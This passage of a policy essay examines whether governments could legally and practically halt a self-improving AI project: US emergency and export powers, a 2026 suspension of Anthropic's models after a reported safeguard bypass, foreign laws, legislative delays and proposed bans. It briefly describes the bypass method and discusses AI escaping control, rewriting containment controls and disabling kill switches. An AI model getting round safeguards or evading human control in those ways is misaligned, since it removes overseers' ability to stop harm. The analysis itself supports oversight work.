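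Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, objects that the act is about production and supply, with the declared purpose of making sure that defense has the goods it needs. Truman and Eisenhower used it to expand industry, Ford to speed up the Alaska pipeline, and Carter to fund synthetic fuels. On her reading, a president may not use it to regulate a technology over a threat that has yet to appear. LawAI had already called a similar argument legally dubious, but both Mehra and LawAI were writing about Biden's reporting rules. Her objection is stronger against a stop order than against those rules, because section 705 mentions collecting information but nothing in the act mentions halting research. The government's best answer would be that putting one customer's order first always delays somebody else's.

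The act also expires unless Congress renews it, and the 2019 renewal ran only to September 2025. Mehra notes that Congress let it lapse in 1990, and that the first President Bush had to imitate parts of it by executive order during the Gulf War.

Export rules are faster. The Commerce Department keeps a list of more than 3,000 items that need a licence for export to some or all countries. It can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. It sent one to Nvidia on 26 August 2022, requiring a licence to sell certain chips to China and Russia. But the rules cover only transfers, so a company that trains a model in Texas with American staff and keeps it there has exported nothing. The rules also generally exempt published software, so they would be little help once a developer had posted a model's weights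 online.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, after declaring an emergency that arises largely abroad. By LawAI's count, presidents had relied on it in 65 of the 71 emergencies declared under the National Emergencies Act since 1976. The president could use it to cut off a project's foreign investors, customers or chip suppliers, but not to forbid an American company to use chips it already owned. The act also exempts "informational materials", and it is unclear whether that includes model weights. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act does not authorise tariffs. The ruling did not affect the power to block transactions, but it suggests that the Court may reject other attempts to claim large new powers under old emergency statutes.

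The oddest candidate is section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934. In a national emergency, it lets the president close or seize devices that emit radio waves and could serve as a navigational aid from more than five miles away. Congress added that wording in 1951 so that enemy bombers could not navigate by American transmitters. LawAI thinks the wording could arguably cover computers and data centres, but says no president has used the power and courts might well reject this reading.

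The government can also attach conditions to its contracts. Courts allow conditions that have a reasonably close connection to economical and efficient procurement. A company can avoid them by giving up federal business, although the government could try to stop its other contractors from dealing with that company. The Federal Trade Commission can demand confidential records for an industry study without accusing anyone of wrongdoing, which would help officials find out what a project is doing. To restrain the project, the commission would have to show a deceptive practice or a likely injury to consumers, and a company that uses its AI only in-house may have no consumers.

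| Power | What it could do | Does it reach training inside the US? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | demand information, redirect chips to other work | perhaps | allocation power unused since the Cold War |
| Export rules | require a licence for transfers to foreigners | only through foreign staff | no hold on a model that stays with Americans |
| Emergency economic powers | block deals with a foreign interest | only through foreign money, chips or customers | exempts informational materials |
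| Communications Act, section 606(c) | close or seize devices | perhaps | never used, and written for radio |
| Contract conditions | withhold federal business | only if the company wants the business | the company can walk away |
| Federal Trade Commission | demand records, act against unfair or deceptive practices | only after building a case | needs deception or likely harm to consumers |

The powers officials regularly use mostly govern trade, sales and the government's own purchases. Those that might apply to a training run in an American data centre have rarely or never been used that way.

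### Taking over the company

A president who found the statutes too narrow might claim that the Constitution allows him to act in an emergency. Harry Truman tried this in April 1952, when a strike threatened to close the steel mills during the Korean War. He ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the industry. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against him six to three, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the power. Justice Robert Jackson added that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress, which had considered and rejected such seizures in 1947.

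The New Republic's article argues that the steel case was different because steel did not threaten the existence of the state, and because government directors without a vote would be gathering intelligence while private owners kept the company. The second argument has some force, since putting an observer on a board takes much less from the owners than seizing their company does. The first does not answer the Court, which had asked where Truman's authority came from, not how dangerous the situation was. Truman had also said that national security was at stake, because soldiers in Korea needed steel.

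The New Republic's article proposes that if a court struck down the plan, the president could ignore the ruling in a true emergency, as Lincoln ignored Chief Justice Taney in 1861. Perhaps the president could, but the plan would then depend on officials and company staff carrying out an order that a court had ruled illegal.

The timeline of *Youngstown* supports this view more than the judgment does. Truman took the mills on 8 April, and the next day a judge refused the companies an emergency order. Another judge ruled for them on 29 April, but higher courts left the government in control until the Supreme Court decided the case on 2 June. The president therefore held the mills for 55 days without legal authority. In an AI case, 55 days would be long enough to interrupt a training run and inspect it, but the company could then start again.

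### Four days in June

The best test of the view so far began on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released a new model in two forms. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse, and gave Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defence. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that nobody had objected.

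On Thursday evening, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Digital Today, citing Politico, describes an emergency meeting that included the treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff. Officials then asked Anthropic to take the models down voluntarily, and it declined. The government called at 1 p.m. on Friday, according to an Anthropic source, and gave the company 90 minutes, but that deadline passed too.

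The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described it as an order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for the company. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut everybody off. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, apparently intended this. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick that the company would not be able to make the model available at all, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." Users had lost access to Fable by about ten o'clock that night.

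A little over a day had passed since Amazon's call, and less than five hours since the letter. The hypothetical state needed 185 days. The American government was faster because Amazon had already done the detecting, Commerce had a type of order ready to use, and Anthropic could carry out the order on its own servers. Anthropic had refused the informal requests and complied only after it received a legal order.

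The government also spent very little time understanding the danger, and may have misunderstood it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models could find the same software flaws that Fable found in Amazon's tests. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report, said the researchers had asked the model to "fix this code" and then turned its fixes into test scripts by hand.

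David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave a very different account, saying that the technique made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had put its product ahead of safety (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). An administration official told Axios that no other model reached the level of Mythos. Even if the company was right about the evidence, a government that feared a catastrophe might accept a mistaken suspension of a few weeks. But each mistake would make the next order harder to defend, and a company that had been wrongly suspended might take a real warning less seriously.

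The government restored access in stages. On 26 June Commerce let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and Tech Policy Press reports that Lutnick's second letter also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a fragile truce. By then Anthropic had taken two steps that no statute required. It had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, though the filter also refused harmless requests more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, along with staff and computing power for testing them.

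### A doubtful order that worked

Bloomberg obtained the unpublished letter and printed its text on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Lutnick cited. The first is a regulation about military-intelligence uses by certain countries, such as China and Russia, which is a strange basis for an order that also shut out Canadians. The second, from the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It fits better, but still only authorises controls on exports.

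Using a model over the internet may not be an export. The customer sends a question and receives an answer, but not the weights or the code. Commerce explained in 2016 that potential access alone does not count as releasing a technology, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Commerce could reply that a foreign rival can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers, a process called distillation. The Harvard essay compares this to working out a program's source code from the version a computer runs, which is also possible, though laborious. The rules still do not treat giving that runnable version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

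Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former adviser at the Commerce Department, thought the letter "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", according to Gizmodo. But Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought the rules might cover some of a hacking model's answers, since they apply to information needed to develop or use a controlled item. He also pointed out, though, that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the controls already applied. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes such letters as fairly routine in the chip trade, but the breadth of this one as unprecedented.

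A customer, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June, but Anthropic itself complied and negotiated. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic would plausibly win in court, but that suing would mostly end the chance of a political settlement. The order therefore stayed in effect for 18 days without a judge ruling on whether it was valid. *Youngstown* was similar, although Truman had to defend his actions in court. In a short emergency, an arguable legal power may be enough for the state to stop a company that has a lot to lose.

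### What the order left alone

Anthropic needed a licence to export the two models or release them to a foreign national. The rule did not require the company to stop training, delete the weights or bar its American employees from using Mythos 5. Anthropic's other models stayed on sale.

If the danger had been the one Smigrodzki and Leitl argued about, an AI about to design its own successor, Anthropic's American researchers could have continued with the same weights and chips. Taking the model away from customers might even have freed some chips for research. The order might also have excluded foreign colleagues who knew how to fix the problem, a risk Rozenshtein pointed out with any control on the weights.

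The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a warehouse full of numbered parts. There was one in June, because the company or its cloud partners controlled the servers that ran both models, but there would have been none for a leaked copy of the weights.

OpenAI delayed its next release, GPT-5.6, at the government's request, without being ordered to. Perez recounts that it complied under protest. The *Guardian* reported the delay on 26 June and the release on 9 July. The government's formal leverage came from voluntary testing agreements, which OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in August 2024 and which Microsoft, Google and xAI had joined by May 2026. OpenAI's main competitor had also just lost its best product overnight, so OpenAI had reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion. But this delay, too, applied only to the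 release, not to the company's own use of the model.

### Europe, Britain and China

The European Commission has stronger written powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and test a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. If it finds a serious and substantiated risk across the Union, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion, compared with $1 million in California.

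This is close to the clear statutory process that Anthropic said it wanted when it objected to the June order. It would probably be slower than Lutnick's letter, because the Commission has to gather evidence and may open a dialogue with the company before it requires anything. The AI Act also does not apply to research and development before a model goes on sale or into service, and the Commission cannot withdraw a model that its developer never offered in Europe. But a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will pass 10^25 operations in training, which might give officials some warning before release.

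Britain has no comparable AI statute, but it has a general emergency law that could apply to a training run. Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make regulations that prohibit activities and confiscate or destroy property. The emergency must threaten serious damage, for instance to human welfare, and must already be happening or about to happen. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. If ministers believed that a data centre in Oxfordshire was days from producing an uncontrollable AI, they could order it to close that afternoon. But they would first have to be convinced that the emergency was real, and the British government did not use these powers even during the Covid pandemic.

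Geography limits Britain more than the law does. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, but British emergency regulations would not apply to a data centre in Iowa. In June, the prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked Washington to exempt British users from the ban on Fable and Mythos, and the Americans refused, according to reports that Mowshowitz quotes.

China's rules on generative AI mostly concern services offered to the public, and its 2023 measures exempt research that a company keeps in-house. But the government can stop a company in other ways. In November 2020, regulators summoned Jack Ma and other leaders of the payments company Ant Group, and the next day the Shanghai stock exchange suspended what would have been the largest share offering in history, two days before trading was due to start. The research exemption probably would not protect a Chinese AI company if senior officials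 wanted it to stop. It is less certain that they would want this, particularly if they thought the project was ahead of its American rivals.

### A company that refuses

Anthropic had already been in a separate dispute with the American government that year. It had a $200 million Pentagon contract but would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, designated the company a supply-chain risk.

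Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked both measures on 26 March. According to Chambers, she found that Anthropic was likely to succeed on its claims that the government had retaliated against its speech, denied it due process and exceeded the statute. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it could simply have stopped using Claude. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* quotes her conclusion that punishing the company was "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation".

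On 27 August the court permanently set aside the designation. The statute required a risk that an adversary would sabotage or subvert a system, and Anthropic had only enforced the terms of its contract in good faith. But Hegseth had made a second designation in March under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

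The two results give mixed support to the view that the state would find a power to use. The Washington judges let the government use a supply-chain law against an American company that had no hostile purpose, and a developer of self-improving AI would probably have none either. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the ruling may make the law usable against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions get in the government's way. The California case shows that a company with good lawyers can get an order blocked in 27 days, at least if officials have said in public that they are angry with it. In a real emergency, officials would be safest documenting the technical danger and not commenting on the company's politics.

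None of these measures stopped Anthropic from developing AI. The government could remove Claude from military systems and forbid contractors to use it in their defence work, but the company kept training and selling models, and 102 days after the president's announcement it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Losing federal business is a weak threat to a company that expects its next model to be worth far more than its federal contracts, and the threat doesn't apply to companies that have none.

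A company could more easily resist a stop order that covered only in-house research. In June, customers and the government could see within hours that Fable had disappeared. If officials had instead told Anthropic to stop using Mythos 5 for research, they would have had to take its word or put inspectors inside the company. The founders of a self-improving project might also have stronger reasons to refuse than a company with a product to restore, especially if they thought that they or a less careful rival were weeks away from a decisive lead.

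Every power on LawAI's list is harder to use against a secret project, because officials need to know where to send the order. For example, the government can demand information under the Defense Production Act, but it has to know whom to ask. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who might be training powerful models that could help with cyberattacks. Those reports would not have covered American groups renting the same chips or companies using their own.

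## How long it takes to pass a new law

If existing powers do not cover a training run inside a company, a legislature can pass a law that does. The hypothetical state in the first section took 90 days to obtain its authority but needed it in fewer than 25. Legislatures have occasionally been that fast. But New York's RAISE Act, California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act took between about nine months and just over three years to pass, counting California's vetoed first attempt, and their main duties took effect months later.

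### From the first warning to the first penalty

A law normally goes through six stages before it stops anyone. Somebody notices a problem, somebody drafts a text, the legislature passes it, it enters into force, a regulator hires staff and writes rules, and the regulator brings its first case. A lot of the time is spent on stages other than passage, though passage is usually what people have in mind when they complain that legislatures are slow.

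The US Treasury, for example, proposed the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in June 2009, nine months after the worst of the financial crisis. Congress passed the law creating it 13 months later, in July 2010, and the bureau opened a year after that. In July 2012, two years after the law passed, it announced its first enforcement action, which required the bank Capital One to pay a penalty.

| Law | Start of the clock | Became law | First use or effect | Time to pass | Time afterwards |
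|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank rescue | Lehman Brothers fails, 15 September 2008 | 3 October 2008 | first payments to banks, 28 October 2008 | 18 days | 25 days |
| USA PATRIOT Act | attacks of 11 September 2001 | 26 October 2001 | same day, for most powers | 45 days | none |
| UK Coronavirus Act | first confirmed British cases, 31 January 2020 | 25 March 2020 | same day, for many powers | 54 days | none |
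| New York RAISE Act | bill introduced, March 2025 | December 2025 | duties begin, January 2027 | 9½ months | 12 months |
| US consumer finance bureau | Treasury proposal, June 2009 | July 2010 | first enforcement, July 2012 | 13 months | 24 months |
| California SB 1047, then SB 53 | SB 1047 introduced, February 2024 | September 2025 | duties begin, January 2026 | 20 months | 3 months |
| EU AI Act | Commission proposal, April 2021 | May 2024 | enforcement powers over general-purpose models, August 2026 | 37 months | 26 months |

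In New York, the wait after the governor's signature is longer than the time it takes to pass the bill. Illinois has a similar gap. Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, but companies need no independent audit until 2028. Legislators choose these gaps to give companies time to prepare and regulators time to recruit, but they could choose shorter ones. A governor can sometimes shorten the wait too. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed an executive order to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026).

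A veto caused most of the delay in passing California's AI safety law. The legislature passed SB 1047 in under seven months, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He signed its milder successor exactly a year later.

Passage was the longest stage for the EU AI Act, but the delay was partly useful because it gave legislators time to add rules for general-purpose models. The Commission's April 2021 draft had none. Legislators were still negotiating when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and they wrote most of these rules after that. If they had finished in 18 months, the law would have left out the models people now worry about most.

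The table leaves out the time it takes to notice a problem, because nobody can date it well. For a ban on self-improving AI, the count could reasonably start with Vinge's 1993 essay, which would make it 33 years so far.

### Laws passed in days

The fast laws in the table all followed an obvious shock and relied on work that officials had already done. The Justice Department had asked Congress for some of the PATRIOT Act's surveillance powers in the 1990s but did not get them. Treasury staff wrote a plan for rescuing the banks, called "Break the Glass", in April 2008, five months before Lehman failed. Britain's coronavirus bill ran to more than 300 pages, but officials had prepared much of it after a 2016 exercise that simulated a flu pandemic. Ministers could therefore introduce it on 19 March 2020 and have it in force six days later.

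Leaders who normally opposed each other also agreed on these laws. The Senate passed the PATRIOT Act by 98 votes to one. Britain's Labour opposition supported the coronavirus bill, which the Commons passed in a day. The bank rescue had the support of President Bush, the leaders of both parties in Congress and both candidates to succeed him, but the House still voted it down on 29 September. Share prices fell sharply that day, and the House passed a revised version four days later.

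None of the three laws needed a new regulator, because the FBI, the Treasury and the health service already existed. Creating a new department after the attacks of 11 September took much longer. President Bush signed the Homeland Security Act 440 days after the attacks, and most of the agencies it merged moved into the department three months later. The PATRIOT Act followed the same attacks under the same president, so the difference probably came from having to design an institution.

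These cases support only limited conclusions because they are the ones that succeeded. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at a school in Newtown, Connecticut. The following April, 54 senators voted for wider background checks on gun buyers, six fewer than needed. The shooting was as visible a shock as any, and the bill was already written, but too many Republicans opposed it.

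Congress faced a smaller test on AI in the summer of 2026, with the Hugging Face break-in in July and Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. Representative Ted Lieu asked House Speaker Mike Johnson to call members back to Washington to pass guardrails (Los Angeles Times, *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI*, 2026). Johnson refused to rush into an emergency session, saying, "We don't need everyone to panic right now." The same month, ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to fast-track pending AI oversight bills (ExecutiveGov, *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). Johnson later told CNBC that he hoped any guardrails would be voluntary (Common Dreams, *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*).

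Four months after the break-in, Congress had not passed any of the proposed bans. The break-in killed nobody and most voters could not see its effects, so it was a weaker shock than those of 2001 and 2008. But disagreement among leaders seems at least as important in explaining the delay. Johnson objected that a ban risked losing a race to China, and that objection would have applied after a larger incident too.

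### What a delay costs in AI progress

A month means little by itself in an argument about whether lawmakers can keep up with AI. It helps to convert the delays into doublings of the time horizon. At the recent rate of one doubling every four months, or about 122 days:

number of doublings = days of delay ÷ 122

growth in time horizon = 2^(number of doublings)

| Delay | Example | Doublings | Time horizon grows by a factor of |
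|---|---|---|---|
| 18 days | US bank rescue, shock to signature | 0.15 | 1.1 |
| 45 days | USA PATRIOT Act, shock to signature | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| 440 days | Homeland Security Act, shock to signature | 3.6 | 12 |
| 22 months | RAISE Act, introduction to duties | 5.5 | 45 |
| 2 years | a typical slow law | 6 | 64 |
| 63 months | EU AI Act, proposal to enforcement powers | 15.75 | about 55,000 |

Suppose the best model can do a 16-hour task on the day legislators start work. If they pass a law in 45 days, the best model by then will be able to do a task of about 21 hours, and the law will still fit the technology they debated. If the law takes two years, six-month tasks will be within reach, and the testimony from the early hearings will be out of date because it described a different kind of machine.

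The last row is mainly a warning about the method. A task 55,000 times as long as a 16-hour one would take a person more than 400 years, and the trend need not continue that far. The results also depend heavily on the doubling time. If it were seven months instead of four, task length would double 3.4 times during the two years it took to pass a law, growing by a factor of about 11.

Time horizons measure the length of tasks AI can complete, not how dangerous it is, so a 64-fold increase does not mean that AI has become 64 times as hard to control. The difficulty could have grown by less than that, or the point of no return could come after the first doubling. Delay also harms some laws more than others. A statute that lets officials halt any dangerous training run will be as useful after six doublings as before, but one that lists particular capabilities or sets a fixed compute threshold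 may be out of date by the time it takes effect.

Even a fast law could miss the hypothetical state's 120-day deadline. If the law took 45 days instead of 90, the state's response time would be 30 + 60 + 45 + 5 = 140 days, which is 20 days too long. If it passed in 18 days, as the bank rescue did, the response would take 113 days and finish seven days before the deadline.

### The bills before Congress

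The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, now before Congress, would forbid self-improving AI, at least for a time. Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September 2026 as S. 5493, and Casar introduced it in the House the next day as H.R. 10538. The Standard reports that the Senate bill went to the commerce committee and the House bill to the oversight committee. In November, the Tom's Guide article *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* described the measure as still in committee.

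The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on other AI systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. During the pause, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy any they had not yet released. The pause would start at once and end only when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). Companies would then need a charter from the department. They would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before deploying it (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). The department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet or disabled.

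The Sanders and Casar bill starts with a pause, so companies would have to wait while the department was being set up and would have a strong interest in seeing it staffed quickly. New York's law, by contrast, lets companies carry on between signature and the date it takes effect. For the timing condition, the federal government would have its authority on the day the president signed the bill. Prosecutors would still have to be willing to use that authority, and an administration that disliked the law could leave violators alone. The pause could also hinder safety work, since a strict ban on modifying models might stop a developer from retraining one to remove a dangerous behavior.

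Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty" in their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. They say the prison terms are similar to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but the nuclear law has a minimum of 25 years.

Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act, which he summarized for CNBC in late September, targets self-improvement more directly. Stan writes that it would ban recursive self-improvement and any model that could rewrite its own main goals or the controls for containing it and switching it off. Developers could resume such work only once federal safeguards were in place and a new agency approved. The agency would license training and deployment, regulate advanced chips, and receive reports from independent auditors inside every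 frontier laboratory. Employees who disabled a kill switch or the logging of a model's actions would face criminal penalties. Khanna said he had based the bill on talks with safety groups, including METR and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and not on requests from AI executives.

In November Casar suggested a shorter bill. He posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) the day after METR published its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration. In an interview released on 11 November, he said a "skinny bill" on the subject might even win Republican support (Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026)). A bill without a new department would avoid the stage that delayed Homeland Security, but its definition would have to be precise enough to work without a regulator interpreting it.

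### Defining what to ban

Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence between announcing their bill in early September and introducing it three weeks later. The definition in their one-page summary covered any system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The introduced version covers systems that exceed human abilities across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. The earlier wording would have covered far more, arguably including some products already on sale. An older Senate bill, S. 2938 from 2025, uses a different definition, which includes long-term autonomous operation, and sets its threshold for advanced AI at 10^26 operations, according to a summary on Congress Docket. At the chip speed used in the first section, a cluster of 100,000 chips would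 reach the Sanders threshold in three days and the S. 2938 threshold in 29.

A compute threshold is easy to check but goes out of date. Even at the slowest rate Barnett cites for falling compute needs, a model that took 10^25 operations to train when the bill passed would take about a ninth of that two years later, so its developer could train it without breaking the pause. The House bill would have the new secretary adjust the threshold annually, which helps if the adjustments keep pace with falling compute needs.

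Legislators have found self-improvement harder to define. Casar told reporters that the bill targets it, but Reason notes that the phrase appears only once in the text, without a definition. The bill would instead ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six such traits, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, deceiving people and, according to Roll Call, an AI's ability to modify its own functions.

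Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, argues that this would outlaw AI already in use. Its best evidence is the sponsors' own press release, which stated that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. According to Tom's Guide, the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. Both could be right, since a simple chatbot may have none of the traits, but Reason's objection looks sound for the leading coding models. American courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids, and the phrase "could lead to" leaves the bill open to that challenge.

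Khanna's description of self-improving AI is too narrow. On television he called it "AI that can train itself" without human beings, and said that nobody can build it yet (IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*). This would exclude a laboratory where AI agents propose every experiment, write all the code and analyse the results while one engineer approves each run, because a person still takes part. A company could comply with a law based on this description by keeping the engineer, and its research would go almost as fast as before. The Sanders and Casar wording would make the laboratory illegal, but it might also ban a coding assistant that helps a graduate student finish an AI project early.

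Replacing "greatly accelerate" with a number might not make the law easier to enforce. Suppose Congress banned any system that doubled the pace of AI progress at the company using it. METR's estimate for Anthropic is 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier rate, which includes values both below and above that limit. A prosecutor could not prove a violation beyond reasonable doubt from that estimate, and the company could not be sure it had complied. A licensing agency could handle the uncertainty better, because it can refuse permission until the applicant supplies better evidence. But the government would have to set up the agency first, which brings back the delay of creating a new department.

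### The elections and the veto

The Sanders and Casar bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won both chambers. Mesa (2026) reports in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* that they won at least 54 Senate seats and, by an Associated Press estimate, about 255 in the House. They take control in January, when any bill the old Congress has not passed lapses and has to be reintroduced. Sanders intends to reintroduce his, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor in the House, wants a pause and a ban at the top of the party's agenda on the first day.

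A bill can pass the House with a simple majority, but most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber.

| Step | Votes needed if everyone votes | Democratic seats | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | about 255 | none |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | at least 54 | up to 6 |
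| Override a veto in the House | 290 | about 255 | about 35 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | at least 54 | up to 13 |

Some Democrats might not agree. The party's new senators include moderates who won in states that Trump carried, and even groups worried about superintelligence have reservations. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but told Roll Call that a "more measured approach" was needed.

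Trump would very probably veto a ban. He told the United Nations General Assembly in September, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports. His term ends on 20 January 2029. If he remained opposed until then and Congress never had the votes to override him, a federal ban would be at least two years away, or about six doublings at the present rate. No stage of drafting or passing the bill need take nearly that long.

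Congress can still put pressure on a president by attaching a short ban to a bill he needs, such as the annual defence bill. Trump vetoed that bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode the veto nine days later, the only time it did so in his first term. Republicans who would never vote for a Department of Artificial Intelligence might accept a narrow clause on self-improvement in a bill that also authorises military pay. A new majority can also investigate without the president's signature. Its committees can summon executives and subpoena internal documents on automated research, which would help officials understand a project sooner, even if it gave them no new power to stop it.

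### When the shock comes too late

Optimists about legislatures cite the laws that passed quickly. They think a Congress that looks paralysed today could pass a ban within weeks of a frightening accident, and that Trump could change his mind as quickly as the House did in 2008. This is plausible, because his administration opposed mandatory licensing in June and forced two models off the market the same month.

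The objection is that a government can pass emergency laws after an attack or a bank failure because it survives the event, but the event that finally convinces everyone of the danger of self-improving AI could be the point of no return. Smigrodzki made this prediction in 2002. If an AI is already beyond control when lawmakers start work, even a law passed in 45 days would be too late.

The pandemic is a useful comparison because it also grew exponentially. Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist who had advised the British government, told MPs in June 2020 that infections had been doubling every three to four days before the lockdown. He estimated that locking down a week earlier would have at least halved the number of deaths. At that rate, infections would double one and a half to two times in the six days Parliament spent on the Coronavirus Act, far more than AI would in 45 days at its current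 pace. In that sense legislators have more time with AI than they had with the virus. But Britain could still bring infections down after acting late, while a government that acts after a point of no return cannot, by definition, undo the delay. Ministers also didn't need the new act to impose the lockdown, which they ordered under a public health law from 1984.

The optimists are right only if there is an accident large enough to make leaders agree but small enough to leave them in control. Sanders has compared the possible scale of an AI catastrophe to Chernobyl, which was terrible but left governments able to respond. Such an accident may well happen in time, particularly in a soft takeoff, since AI agents have already caused several minor ones. Events in 2026 suggest that minor accidents are not enough to make leaders agree. It would be reckless to count on the next one being the right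 size, and in a hard takeoff there might be no time for one.

Legislators can prepare the text of a law even if they cannot get the leaders' agreement. Congress refused some surveillance powers in the 1990s, then adopted them within weeks of the September 11 attacks in 2001. Similarly, if Trump vetoed a ban in 2027, it might still become law quickly after an AI accident in 2028. Any mistakes in its definitions would probably become law too, because a frightened Congress would be unlikely to spend long checking terms such as "greatly accelerate".

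## Whether a stop order would work in practice

Even if a minister has the authority to order a self-improving AI project to stop, and signs an order that no judge will block, officials still have to find the project, work out who controls it, halt its computers, secure its weights and keep its staff from starting again. The hypothetical state in the first section set aside five days for all this. That is realistic for switching off a data centre at a known address, but probably far too short for the rest.

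### Finding the data centre

Frontier training is hard to hide because it takes so much equipment. Barnett estimates that it takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, and few companies can make them. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It*, names Taiwan's TSMC as the main manufacturer. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes a key machine used to produce the most advanced chips. The machine weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to copy this supply chain. A government that could read a few companies' sales records would therefore know where most new chips went.

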